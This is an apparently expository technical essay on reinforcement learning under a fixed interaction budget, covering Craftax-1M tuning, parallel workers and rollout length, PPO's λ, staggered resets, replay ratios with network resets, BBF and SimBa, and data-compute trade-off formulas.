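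Unequal tuning is another danger. For Craftax-1M, Matthews and colleagues ran separate searches for ICM and E3B, two methods that reward agents for exploring. RND, a third exploration method, has the same settings at one million and one billion interactions, so it apparently didn't get its own search. Matthews and colleagues found little difference between the three methods at one million, but RND may not have been at its best.

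A tuning search with 1,000 trials of one million interactions each uses a billion interactions, as many as a full Craftax-1B run, but the budget counts only the one million used to train the final agent. Such a search is quick in Craftax but would usually be impossible on a physical robot, where sample efficiency matters most.

Leaving the search out of the count is reasonable if the same settings then work on many new tasks, because researchers run the search only once. If every new task needs its own search of this size, learning each one takes about a thousand times as much experience as the benchmark reports.

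### Wider access

Before short benchmarks became common, the computing power that experiments required kept many researchers out. Agarwal and colleagues note that under the standard protocol, five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 GPU days. Aitchison and colleagues looked at 17 algorithms that a public website listed with results on all 57 Atari games. Only one came from a group outside Google and DeepMind. By contrast, anyone with a good gaming computer can run Craftax-1M. EnvPool's documentation also describes a C++ version of Craftax that doesn't need JAX, which should help researchers who use other tools.

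But researchers can also reduce computation without shortening the runs. Aitchison and colleagues found five Atari games whose scores predict an algorithm's median score over all 57 to within about 10 percent, using less than a tenth of the computation. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) collects nearly 25,000 training runs, totaling more than eight years of running time, so that others can compare their methods with existing results instead of repeating the experiments.

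Laboratories with more hardware still have an advantage when runs are short. The interaction budget doesn't limit the number of tuning trials, so a laboratory with 100 times as much hardware can run 100 times as many. It also has the compute to train agents with large world models, whose million-interaction runs can take two days.

### Automated search for algorithms

Short runs are particularly useful for programs that do research by trial and error. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a common setup, in which an AI agent edits one file of code, runs a fixed test, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this hundreds of times without supervision. The method suits any task with a fast, automatic measure of success, such as Craftax-1M. It can also work on more complicated projects. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a coding agent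 used four GPUs to improve how a simulated four-legged robot walks, and had to solve engineering problems as well as choose settings.

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson used language models to invent new learning algorithms (*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, 2026). In each round, a model wrote at least 24 candidates by rewriting part of an existing algorithm or combining two. The researchers trained every candidate on five simple control tasks, with five seeds per task, and the better ones replaced the weakest in the population. To encourage new ideas, they banned several standard techniques, including the value estimates that most modern algorithms rely on.

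Sygkounas and colleagues ran each search for ten rounds, and each round took about 30 hours on four GPUs. In their final tests, they trained for 500,000 or one million steps, depending on the task. If the search used the same lengths, each candidate needed 20 million steps and a whole search at least 4.8 billion. If each task took a thousand times as many steps, almost no one could run this kind of search.

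The two best algorithms both plan ahead with a learned model of the environment. One of them averaged 248 on a swimming task that the search had not used, compared with 95 for PPO and 88 for soft actor-critic. But on a two-legged walking task that the search had also not used, it averaged 1,604, compared with 3,163 for PPO and 4,595 for soft actor-critic.

These numbers are hard to interpret because Sygkounas and colleagues scored every algorithm, including the established ones, by the best version of its agent at any point in training. Agarwal and colleagues had warned against comparing such maximum scores with performance at the end of training. The choice matters here because the new algorithms often reached a high score and then lost it. The search also rewarded high peak scores, so it did not favor algorithms that keep what they learn.

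An automated search can overfit in the same way as a human one. In 2025, Goldie and colleagues asked a language model to improve the part of PPO that limits changes to the policy. They let it search on one set of tasks and tested the results on others, including Craftax-Classic. Its proposals did worse than those of other search methods on the search tasks but best on the new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO, which already works on a wide range of tasks. The language model also needed far fewer trials, typically tens of algorithms, while evolutionary searches can require thousands.

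Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built a system that applies this separation routinely. It generates research tasks in many areas of machine learning and hides the final test until the AI agent has finished. In one example, the agent develops a reinforcement learning algorithm on a simulated robot and an Atari-like game, and the system then tests the algorithm on a different robot and on Craftax.

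They tested three open-weight language models and compared the resulting algorithms using Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. The best model scored 98 points below the standard human-written code on the data available during the search, and 146 points below it on the hidden tests. Some failures, both its own and its competitors', came from code that worked only with the exact data formats used in the search. Stronger models may well do better overall, but they will also be prone to overfitting to the tests used during the search.

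Goldie and colleagues also tried to improve the agent by repeatedly revising its instructions. After 30 revisions using the same task, the agent's rating on hidden tests in familiar research areas was 965, compared with 1,067 when each revision used a different task. The agent's scores on the visible data did not rise steadily with the number of tasks, so a researcher who looked only at those scores would have missed the benefit of variety.

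## Splitting one million interactions among parallel workers

Matthews and colleagues report "superior performance with massive parallelism of workers" on Craftax-1M, despite its small budget. This is puzzling because every worker's steps count towards the same million, so 256 workers together get only as much experience as one worker would get alone. Parallel workers save time, but if they also raise the score, it must be because they change what data each batch contains or how many batches there are.

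### Workers, batches and updates

If N workers each collect a rollout of T steps between PPO's policy updates, each batch contains N × T interactions. A budget of M interactions allows M / (N × T) updates, and each worker takes M / N steps over the whole run. Each update consists of many gradient steps, because PPO passes over the batch repeatedly and splits it into minibatches on every pass.

For Craftax-1M, Matthews and colleagues use 256 workers and 16-step rollouts, so each batch contains 4,096 interactions and the one-million budget allows about 244 updates. PPO makes four passes over each batch, with eight minibatches of 512 interactions per pass, for 32 gradient steps per update and about 7,800 in total. Each worker takes about 3,900 steps, enough for about 20 episodes of 200 steps.

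The table compares this with other ways of dividing the million, assuming four passes and eight minibatches throughout. The numbers are rounded.

| Workers × rollout length | Batch | Policy updates | Gradient steps | Steps per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 16 (Craftax-1M setting) | 4,096 | 244 | 7,800 | 3,900 |
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 244 | 7,800 | 15,600 |
| 16 × 256 | 4,096 | 244 | 7,800 | 62,500 |
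| 16 × 16 | 256 | 3,900 | 125,000 | 62,500 |
| 1,024 × 64 (Craftax-1B setting) | 65,536 | 15 | 480 | 980 |
| 1,000,000 × 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 32 | 1 |

With 16 workers and 256-step rollouts, the agent gets the same number of updates from batches of the same size as in the Craftax-1M setting. The only difference is that each batch contains a few long stretches of play instead of many short ones. If the rollouts are shortened to 16 steps, the agent updates 16 times as often, but each batch is a sixteenth of the size and therefore much noisier.

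The Craftax-1B setting works well with a billion interactions, which allow about 15,000 updates, but a million interactions allow only 15. PPO's clipping removes the benefit of making an action more than 20 percent likelier in one update. An untrained agent chooses each of Craftax's 43 actions about 2.3 percent of the time. If every update made the right action 20 percent likelier, the agent would still choose it only about 36 percent of the time after 15 updates. Clipping isn't a strict limit, and a probability can rise by more than 20 percent in one update, but the agent can still change its behaviour only 15 times.

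Frequent updates also matter because the agent's data depends on its skills. An agent can't learn what a pickaxe is good for until it has made one in some episodes, and it rarely makes one until it has learned to collect wood and build a table. Each update gives it a chance to collect data with a better policy.

If a million workers each take one step, all the data comes from the untrained policy at the very start of an episode. No worker gets far enough to make a pickaxe. The agent updates once, with no interactions left to use what it learned. Adding workers must therefore eventually hurt performance, and the best number depends on the budget.

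### The evidence for the Craftax claim

Matthews and colleagues support their claim with the table of settings they tuned for Craftax-1M. They considered 16, 64 and 256 workers and chose 256, and they considered rollouts of 16, 64 and 256 steps and chose 16. But they don't publish the returns of the settings they rejected, so readers can't tell how much better 256 workers did.

The random search also varied the learning rate, the network size and several other settings, so the winning combination may have done well because of one of those, or by luck. It used the most workers and the shortest rollouts the search allowed, so a more extreme split, such as 512 workers taking eight steps each, might have done better.

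256 workers is also a modest number to call "massive". The same researchers use 1,024 for Craftax-1B and ran up to 4,096 in their speed tests, but they list nothing above 256 for the small budget. Dedieu and colleagues collect a batch of similar size on Craftax-Classic with 48 workers and longer rollouts. Their agents play an easier game and learn from images, so this doesn't contradict the claim, but good results at one million interactions evidently don't require hundreds of workers.

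It would be easy to test directly how much the number of workers matters when the number of updates stays the same. The values that Matthews and colleagues searched include three ways of making a batch of 4,096: 256 × 16, 64 × 64 and 16 × 256. Researchers could tune the other settings separately for each split, then train each with many seeds.

### Batch size: cleaner updates or more of them

Adding workers can change training in two ways. If the rollout length stays the same, the batch grows and the agent gets fewer updates. If rollouts become proportionally shorter, the batch stays the same size but contains more varied data. Studies of parallel training often mix these two effects.

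A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the policy. If the interactions were independent, the error in that estimate would shrink with the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 4,096 would have a quarter of the error of a batch of 256, but the agent would get a sixteenth as many updates.

In principle, the small batches should do as well as large ones. The errors in sixteen small steps can average out if the steps go in roughly the right direction, and the later steps use data from a slightly better policy. But this works only if the steps are small enough. PPO usually uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales each gradient by its recent size. The length of a step therefore depends mainly on the learning rate, and a noisy batch can produce a step as long as a cleaner batch would, but in a worse direction. Matthews and colleagues considered only learning rates between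 0.0002 and 0.0004 for PPO, which may not have been low enough for small batches.

Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, tested how batch size affects learning on a fixed budget. Their agent moved around a small grid of four rooms for 50,000 episodes of 40 steps each, or two million interactions in total. They divided the episodes into batches of 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000, so the number of policy updates ranged from 5,000 with the smallest batches to 10 with the largest. The agent had to spread its visits over as many cells as possible in one task and divide its final positions among three corners in the other.

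Larger batches generally led to slower improvement per interaction. Every batch consisted of complete, independent episodes, so rollout length can't explain the difference. The result fits the arithmetic above, since beyond some point the added accuracy of each update doesn't make up for having fewer updates.

However, Lin and colleagues chose their settings using batches of 2,000 episodes and didn't retune them for each batch size. An agent with large batches has more accurate estimates and could probably take larger steps, so retuning might narrow the gap. Their algorithm also wasn't PPO, and the grid had only 104 cells the agent could enter. Even their smallest batch contained 400 interactions from ten episodes, so the experiment doesn't show that tiny batches work well. A second algorithm, which kept old episodes and learned from them again, did better than all five.

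### More workers for the same batch

Suppose instead that the batch stays at 4,096 interactions while the number of workers changes. Consecutive steps in a game are very similar because the player is usually in the same place with the same possessions. The hundredth step in a cave therefore adds less information than the first step in a new world. If episodes last 200 steps on average, a batch from 256 workers taking 16 steps each contains pieces of about 275 different episodes, compared with about 36 for 16 workers taking 256 steps each.

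A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that any two steps in the same rollout have correlation ρ and that steps from different workers are independent. The variance of an average over the batch is then proportional to

(1 + (T − 1)ρ) / (N × T)

If steps from the same worker are uncorrelated, only the size of the batch matters. If every pair of them has a correlation of ρ = 0.05, the 4,096 interactions are worth about 2,340 independent ones when 256 workers collect them, but only about 300 when 16 workers do. Real correlations fade as steps get further apart, so the true difference is probably smaller. Even so, extra workers can help without adding data, because the same number of interactions contains less repetition.

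Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, made the comparison that is missing for Craftax. They trained PPO on ten Atari games for 100 million steps, with five seeds per game. They compared the standard setting of eight workers taking 128 steps each with 128 workers taking eight steps each. Both settings give a batch of 1,024 interactions and the same number of updates. The agent with 128 workers had a higher interquartile mean across games.

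To test whether the agent with 128 workers collected more varied data, Mayor and colleagues projected the data onto a two-dimensional map, divided the map into a grid and calculated the share of cells that contained at least one point. That agent covered more of the map, which supports the explanation based on variety. But a better player also sees more of a game, so the wider coverage could be partly a result of the agent's higher scores.

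They also found that enlarging the batch by adding workers helped more than enlarging it by lengthening rollouts, both on the ten Atari games and on two games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically. With the batch size fixed, using more workers also improved results on simulated robots in Isaac Gym.

More workers also made the agent more tolerant of repeated training on the same data. PPO normally makes four passes over each batch. When Mayor and colleagues raised this to eight or 16, performance fell, but doubling the number of workers fully made up for the loss at eight passes. The batch also doubled in this experiment, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from more varied data rather than the larger batch.

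The same problem affects their measurements of the network itself. With more workers, fewer neurons were dormant (their output stayed close to zero), internal representations were more varied, weights were smaller and gradients had fewer extreme values. Mayor and colleagues take these as signs that the network remains able to learn. But they increased the number of workers at a fixed rollout length, so the batches grew and the number of updates fell. Fewer updates could by themselves leave a network with smaller weights. The measurements are good evidence for collecting large batches in parallel, but not for replacing long rollouts with more workers.

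The benefit of adding workers also depends on the algorithm. Mayor and colleagues repeated the Atari experiments with PQN, which also collects fresh data from parallel workers but learns to estimate the return from each action instead of adjusting action probabilities directly. Adding workers slightly improved some measurements and barely changed the scores. Mayor and colleagues suspect the difference comes from what the two algorithms train their networks to do, but they didn't test this. PQN can still compete with PPO on other tasks, as in *Multi-Agent Craftax*, where its final returns on a cooperative version of the game were comparable to those of two PPO variants.

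These Atari runs were 100 times as long as a Craftax-1M run and included almost 98,000 updates. The comparison at a fixed batch size is still relevant, because both agents updated equally often. But an advantage measured over 100 million steps may not appear within the first million, when the agent's estimates of future reward are still poor.

### What shorter rollouts cost

Those estimates matter because a short rollout usually ends in the middle of an episode. To judge an action, PPO needs to know how much reward follows it. It can add up the rewards up to the end of the rollout, but for everything after that it has to use the estimate of a second network, called the value network. This is known as bootstrapping. The estimate for an action followed by n recorded rewards is

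r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV

where V is the value network's estimate for the situation reached after n steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If V is wrong, the agent learns the wrong lesson. Shorter rollouts make V more important.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, found that this drawback can outweigh the benefit of variety. They trained more than 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks to test over 50 design choices. The budget was one million steps for the hopper, the half-cheetah and a two-legged walker, and two million for a four-legged ant and a humanoid. They tested each agent every 100,000 steps and averaged the results, so agents that learned quickly scored higher.

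In the experiment on data collection, Andrychowicz and colleagues tried 2,000 random combinations of settings per task, with three seeds each. They drew the number of workers from 64, 128 and 256, and separately drew the batch size from 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 interactions. Adding workers therefore shortened the rollouts without enlarging the batches. Rollouts lasted between two and 64 steps. For each number of workers, they took the 95th percentile of scores, which is roughly what a researcher could expect after trying 20 combinations.

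Performance fell sharply on some tasks as the number of workers rose. Andrychowicz and colleagues think the likely causes are the shorter stretches of experience and the earlier bootstrapping. Batch size also made a considerable difference, and they recommend tuning it where possible.

This result seems to contradict that of Mayor and colleagues, since both studies varied the number of workers independently of batch size. The type of task can't fully explain the difference, because Mayor and colleagues also saw gains on simulated robots. But they went from eight workers to 128 on Atari, while Andrychowicz and colleagues went from 64 to 256, so the results could both be right if the best number lies somewhere in between. The budgets also differed, and an agent with only a million steps spends a larger part of its training with a poor value network. A score averaged over all of training counts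 that early period fully.

How much short rollouts harm learning also depends on a setting called λ. PPO usually combines estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, giving the n-step estimate a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. A higher λ favours estimates based on many recorded rewards and relies less on the value network. When only n steps of the rollout remain, PPO gives the longest available estimate the share of the weight, λⁿ, that would have gone to estimates looking beyond the rollout's end.

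Andrychowicz and colleagues set λ to 0.95 in their data-collection experiment. With a batch of 2,048, going from 64 workers to 256 shortens the rollouts from 32 steps to eight. This raises the share of weight affected, averaged over the steps in a rollout, from 48 percent to 80 percent. Matthews and colleagues use a λ of 0.8 for Craftax-1M, where going from 16 workers to 256 raises the share from about 2 percent to 24 percent.

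So the short rollouts in Craftax-1M may do little harm because PPO already relies heavily on the value network. If so, researchers should tune the number of workers and λ together. Someone who copies the 256 workers but keeps a λ of 0.95 could get a worse result and wrongly conclude that parallelism doesn't help.

### Workers that move in step

The argument about variety assumes that different workers are in different situations. At the start of training they usually aren't, because every worker begins an episode at the same time. With 16-step rollouts, the first batch contains only the first 16 steps of each worker's episode, the second batch contains steps 17 to 32, and so on.

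If all episodes have the same length, the workers also finish together, and the cycle repeats. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) argue in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that this can seriously damage learning. For many updates in a row, the agent trains on only one part of the episode, and it can forget what it learned about the other parts before it sees them again.

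One remedy is to start the workers at different points in the episode. Before training begins, each group of workers plays a different number of steps, for instance with random actions. If rollouts last 16 steps, one group starts training at step 0, the next at step 16, the next at step 32 and so on, until the groups cover the whole episode. Every batch then contains data from all stages of the task, and PPO itself doesn't have to change.

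Bharthulwar and colleagues tested this on a simple artificial task, a chain of levels with one correct action on each. The agent gains half a point for the correct action and loses half a point for any other. Ordinary PPO did worse as episodes grew longer relative to the rollouts, while PPO with staggered workers continued to do well. Starting episodes at random levels helped ordinary PPO a little, but less than deliberately staggering the workers did.

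They also varied how easily the agent could move on without mastering a level. Ordinary PPO did best when it had to learn each level before seeing the next, and the gap widened when the agent could advance by chance. They report that on harder simulated robotics tasks, staggering improved sample efficiency and final performance, and the agents made better use of additional workers.

This is probably less of a problem in Craftax. Its episodes usually end when the player dies, which happens at different times for different workers, so the workers soon reach different points in their episodes. With episodes of about 200 steps, they would be roughly synchronized for the first dozen updates, about 5 percent of the run. The game also makes players learn some skills before they can use others, somewhat like the stricter version of the chain.

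The half-cheetah task is a much worse case, because nothing ends an episode before its limit of 1,000 steps. With the default settings of Andrychowicz and colleagues, each of 256 workers takes eight steps per batch, so an episode spans 125 updates. A million steps allow 488 updates, so each worker gets through fewer than four episodes. This could be another reason why training with many workers did badly in their study, though they don't list it among the likely causes.

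Staggering 256 workers evenly across 200-step episodes takes about 24,000 steps in total before training starts. Under a strict reading of the rules, these steps count against the million and use up about 2.4 percent of it. That is a small share to give up if the agent would otherwise waste its first dozen updates, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on Craftax-1M.

### When parallel workers only save time

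Much of the enthusiasm for parallel training comes from research that doesn't limit interactions. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes training a walking policy in minutes by simulating thousands of robots on a graphics processor. This was several orders of magnitude faster than earlier work, and the policy worked on a real robot. The researchers had to change the algorithm and its usual settings to use so many workers effectively, and they say they weren't trying to produce the best possible policy.

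Their result is about speed, not sample efficiency. In a simulator that takes almost no time to produce data, an agent can use ten times as many interactions and still finish sooner. A benchmark with a fixed budget doesn't allow those extra interactions.

Even so, parallel workers can save a lot of time within a fixed budget. Increasing the number of workers from 16 to 256 cuts the sequential rounds of play needed for a million interactions from 62,500 to about 3,900. In *Multi-Agent Craftax*, training speed rises steadily as the number of parallel games grows into the thousands. Andrychowicz and colleagues also recommend many workers for faster training, but warn that the agent may learn less from each interaction.

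With a budget of one million interactions, the evidence suggests that extra workers are most likely to improve the score when they replace long, repetitive rollouts with shorter ones and keep the batch the same size. Craftax is a promising case because its worlds differ between episodes. The gain should shrink, and may turn into a loss, once rollouts become so short that the agent depends mainly on an unreliable value network. Extra workers that enlarge the batch can help while the updates are very noisy. After that, the run finishes sooner, but the agent misses updates it needs.

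The best division may also change during a run. Mayor and colleagues suggest adjusting the number of workers and the rollout length as training progresses, but leave this to future work. An agent could start with few workers and long rollouts, while its value network is still poor, and switch to many workers and short rollouts later. If the batch stayed at 4,096 interactions, the switch would not reduce the number of updates.

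## Learning more from each interaction by training on it repeatedly

PPO discards each batch after a few passes, but an agent with a replay memory can keep training on old data for as long as its designers are willing to run the computation. The replay ratio is the number of gradient steps per interaction. With the same budget of one million interactions, a ratio of 1 means one million gradient steps and a ratio of 8 means eight million.

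The average number of times the agent uses each interaction is the replay ratio multiplied by the batch size. TD3, with a ratio of 1, uses each interaction about 100 times, and at a ratio of 8 it would use each one 800 times. PPO with the Craftax-1M settings takes about 0.008 gradient steps per interaction, but its batches are large enough that it uses each interaction four times.

Extra gradient steps can help because these agents learn by bootstrapping. After action a in situation s brings reward r and leads to situation s′, training moves Q(s, a), the value network's estimate for that action, a little towards

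r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is an action the policy would take next. The gap between the estimate and this target is the temporal-difference error. A reward first changes the estimate for the action just before it, then the estimate for the action before that, and so on. With more gradient steps, the effect reaches earlier actions without any new data.

### What goes wrong at high ratios

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) shows the danger of repeated training with an extreme case. A soft actor-critic agent collected 100 interactions with a simulated four-legged robot, trained on them for 100,000 gradient steps, and then continued normally. It had not recovered after almost a million new interactions.

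In a second experiment, the agent took nine gradient steps per interaction throughout and performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its recorded data to a new agent with random weights, which learned quickly. The failed agent had collected good enough data but could no longer learn from it.

Replay memories make this worse because the earliest interactions are available for the whole run. If the agent draws uniformly from everything stored, it uses interaction number i about σB·ln(M/i) times, where σ is the replay ratio, B the batch size and M the budget. In a run of one million interactions, the agent uses its thousandth interaction about ten times as often as its 500,000th, although it was playing much worse when it collected the earlier one.

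Overestimated values are another problem, because an estimate that is too high can raise others, which can raise it further. In one standing task, Nikishin and colleagues saw estimates grow out of control and stay too high for hundreds of thousands of steps. In another task, the agent reached the goal in about 2 percent of its recorded episodes, but its value network had converged to a useless solution and learned nothing from those successes.

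Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to fit new targets. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues argue that this loss grows with the number of updates. At a high replay ratio, a network may lose its ability to learn before the agent has collected enough data.

### Resets and other remedies

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues replace some or all of the network's weights with random ones at regular intervals, keep the replay memory and continue training. Performance drops sharply after each reset but usually recovers quickly, because the network can retrain on the stored data. Emptying the memory as well seriously harmed performance.

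With resets, soft actor-critic's interquartile mean on DeepMind Control rose from 501 to 656, out of a maximum of 1,000. The 95 percent intervals overlap, but the benefit was much larger at high replay ratios, and at a ratio of 32 resets more than doubled performance. Resets made little difference on tasks where the agent already succeeded without them.

D'Oro and colleagues found that higher ratios of updates to interactions need more frequent resets. Their modified agents kept improving on both Atari 100k and DeepMind Control with about ten times as many updates as usual.

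Performance collapses temporarily after a reset, and how much this lowers a benchmark score depends on when performance is measured. An average over all of training includes every collapse, and a test at exactly one million interactions can give a low score if a reset has just happened. On a physical robot, a collapse could cause a fall. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training on stored data for a while after each reset before the agent acts again.

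Other remedies are meant to prevent the damage. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each gradient step, and normalization keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li et al., 2023) recommends judging whether such measures are working by tracking the temporal-difference error on interactions that the agent doesn't train on.

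Larger networks can help too, which is surprising if the problem is overfitting. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*. A small network has to use the same internal features for many situations, so correcting one estimate disturbs others, which then become part of the next training targets. Large batches make this worse in small networks because they push the estimates more precisely towards these poor targets.

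To test this, Fu and colleagues trained a second value network, which had no influence on the agent, to copy the first one's targets. Even a large second network had high errors on held-out data when a small network produced the targets, but a smaller second network could match a large network's targets quite well. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the size of the network learning from them.

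### BBF

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) combined many of these remedies in an Atari agent called BBF. BBF builds on SR-SPR, the Atari agent from D'Oro and colleagues. SR-SPR trains its network both to estimate values and to predict its own internal description of future frames, so the agent can learn even when rewards are rare.

BBF takes 8 gradient steps per interaction, or 800,000 in 100,000 interactions. This replay ratio of 8 compares with 0.25 for DQN, the Atari agent from 2015. BBF's network has 15 layers, each four times as wide as in the standard version of its design. Every 40,000 gradient steps, BBF replaces the final layers with random weights and moves the image-processing layers halfway towards random values. It also uses weight decay.

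After each reset, BBF first estimates returns by adding up ten recorded rewards before relying on its value network, which speeds up learning. Over the next 10,000 gradient steps, it reduces the number of rewards to three, which is slower but more accurate in the long run. Meanwhile, it raises the discount factor γ from 0.97 to 0.997, so distant rewards gradually count for more.

These parts depend on one another. When Schwarzer and colleagues simply enlarged SR-SPR's network, its performance collapsed, but BBF improved as they widened its network, up to about four times the standard width. The benefit of weight decay grew with the replay ratio.

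On Atari 100k, BBF's interquartile mean was 1.045, where 1 is human level. EfficientZero, which plans with a world model, had already reached 1.020, and SR-SPR scored 0.631. But BBF's score is an aggregate, and the agent beat the human score on only 12 of the 26 games. On *Private Eye*, it scored about 40 points, compared with 69,571 for the human.

BBF's main advantage over EfficientZero was that it needed less computation. One run took ten hours on half of an A100 GPU, or about five GPU-hours. EfficientZero needed four GPUs for 8.5 hours, or 34 GPU-hours, as well as about 512 processor cores. The replay ratios alone don't explain this difference. EfficientZero's ratio was only 1.2, but its batches were eight times as large, so it trained on each interaction about as often as BBF did.

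Schwarzer and colleagues also checked whether BBF's design worked only on the benchmark's 26 games. They tested BBF on 29 other Atari games and added "sticky actions", a 25 percent chance at each step that the game repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. Sticky actions did little harm to BBF's performance. The other games were much harder for BBF, but also harder for DQN. BBF's design choices generally helped even more on these games than on the original 26.

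On both sets of games, BBF trained on 100,000 interactions roughly matched DQN trained on 50 million, the full Atari protocol and 500 times as much data. The paper also compares BBF's two hours of play with 256 hours for DQN, which would be a factor of only about 130, but either reduction is very large. The test is good evidence that BBF hadn't overfitted to the 26 games. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of environment, and DQN was by then an old and fairly weak baseline.

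Schwarzer and colleagues also ran BBF for one million interactions at a ratio of 2. By the end, it performed as well as Rainbow does after 20 million. This longer run used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the standard one, because it took two million gradient steps instead of 800,000.

### One million steps in continuous control

Researchers have pushed repeated training furthest on simulated robots. For these tasks, D'Oro and colleagues built SR-SAC, a version of soft actor-critic with full resets and a replay ratio of 32. It takes 32 gradient steps per interaction, or 32 million over a million interactions.

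*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) introduced BRO, which uses more of its computation on a larger value network. It clearly outperformed earlier methods, including SR-SAC, when learning from measurements of the robot's body. BRO still needs resets. According to Fu and colleagues, it reinitializes the whole agent every 2.5 million gradient steps, or every 250,000 interactions at 10 gradient steps per interaction.

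Better network design soon made resets less important. *SimBa* (2024) tested soft actor-critic with a new network at replay ratios of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Performance rose with each increase in the ratio, even without resets. BRO without resets scored below 300 points at every ratio. Resets still helped SimBa, which at a ratio of 8 beat BRO at a ratio of 10.

A successor, SimbaV2, scales the network's internal vectors to a fixed length and predicts a distribution over possible returns instead of a single number. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a recent state-of-the-art method and builds on it. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose main experiments use one million steps, also builds on SimbaV2, but trains only small adjustments to the large value network, which have few parameters. This raised the average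 return on simulated walking tasks from 32.5 to 35.6. The gain of about 10 percent is promising but not conclusive, because the learning curves use only five seeds.

These agents can use very different amounts of computation for the same million interactions, and a learning curve plotted against interactions doesn't show the difference. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) uses network sizes of 4.92 million weights for BRO and 150,000 for an ordinary soft actor-critic in its calculations. With equal batch sizes, BRO at a ratio of 10 therefore needs about 330 times as much computation to train its value network as soft actor-critic at a ratio of 1.

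Comparisons also often reuse published curves. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), which introduced an agent that plans with a learned model, took many of its competitors' results from files released with earlier papers. This is sensible, since rerunning every agent would take a lot of compute, but the curves are matched only on the number of environment steps.

However, more gradient steps aren't always the best way to improve. In *AltNet* (2025), soft actor-critic improved when its replay ratio rose from 1 to 8 but did much worse at 32. The paper's method outperformed soft actor-critic at any ratio with fewer updates. *V-Simba* (2026) reports better results than earlier agents that learn from images and faster training than DrQ-v2, a common baseline. It saves time by shrinking the images early in the network.

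### Exchanging computation for data

A new method that needs less data and less computation is better. But researchers often get the same algorithm to learn from less data by training it more, which takes more computation. The data-compute frontier is the set of combinations of data and computation that reach a given return, where neither can be reduced without increasing the other.

Rybkin and colleagues measured this frontier on simulated robot tasks. They found that the number of interactions D needed to reach a target return follows

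D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

where σ is the replay ratio, and D_min, β and α depend on the task and the target. Raising the ratio reduces the second term, but no amount of repeated training brings D below D_min. The computation is roughly

C(σ) ≈ 10·N·B(σ)·σ·D(σ)

where N is the size of the network and B(σ) is the best batch size at that ratio. The factor of 10 covers the calculations needed to train the value network on one interaction.

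For soft actor-critic on four OpenAI Gym tasks, the fitted formula was D = D_min·(1 + (σ/4.02)^−0.69), with a D_min of 78,000 on the half-cheetah. The following numbers come from putting those values into the two formulas.

| Replay ratio | Interactions needed | Gradient steps | Computation (ratio 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282,000 | 282,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 204,000 | 409,000 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 156,000 | 625,000 | 1.4 |
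| 8 | 127,000 | 1,010,000 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 108,000 | 1,730,000 | 2.5 |

As the ratio σ rises, the best batch size shrinks in proportion to σ^−0.33 on these tasks, so computation rises more slowly than the number of gradient steps. The best learning rate also falls. When Rybkin and colleagues used settings tuned for a ratio of 2 at other ratios, performance was worse than it could have been, especially at high ratios. Poor tuning may therefore partly explain some reported failures at high ratios.

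Fu and colleagues extended the formula to include network size:

D(σ, N) ≈ D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

For seven medium-difficulty DeepMind Control tasks, a formula for the number of interactions needed to reach the target is D = 372,000·(1 + (1.26/σ)^1.01 + (633,000/N)^0.89), where σ is the replay ratio and N is the number of network weights. By this formula, an agent with 633,000 weights and a replay ratio of 1 needs about 1.21 million interactions. With eight times as much computation per interaction, it would need about 800,000 if only the replay ratio were raised, about 900,000 if only the network were enlarged, and about 680,000 if both were multiplied by 2.8.

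This example is only a rough guide because all the runs behind that fit used the same batch size. But Fu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on four tasks where they had tuned the batch size. Raising only the replay ratio required 26 percent more data on average than scaling the ratio and the network together, and enlarging only the network required 11 percent more. They suggest starting with a larger network and a modest increase in the replay ratio.

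The formulas predict when an agent first reaches a target, which can happen before it performs reliably. Both studies smoothed their learning curves so that they never fell, and Fu and colleagues removed the drops after resets. Both studies fitted their formulas only to agents with value networks on simulated robots, so the numbers may not carry over to a game such as Craftax.

### What a fixed interaction budget rewards

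If a benchmark allowed 150,000 interactions on the half-cheetah, soft actor-critic would, according to the table, reach the target at ratios of 8 and 16 but not at a ratio of 1. If the benchmark instead allowed 300,000 gradient steps and unlimited interactions, only the agent with a ratio of 1 would reach the target. The ranking depends on which resource the benchmark limits, even though the algorithm is the same in every case.

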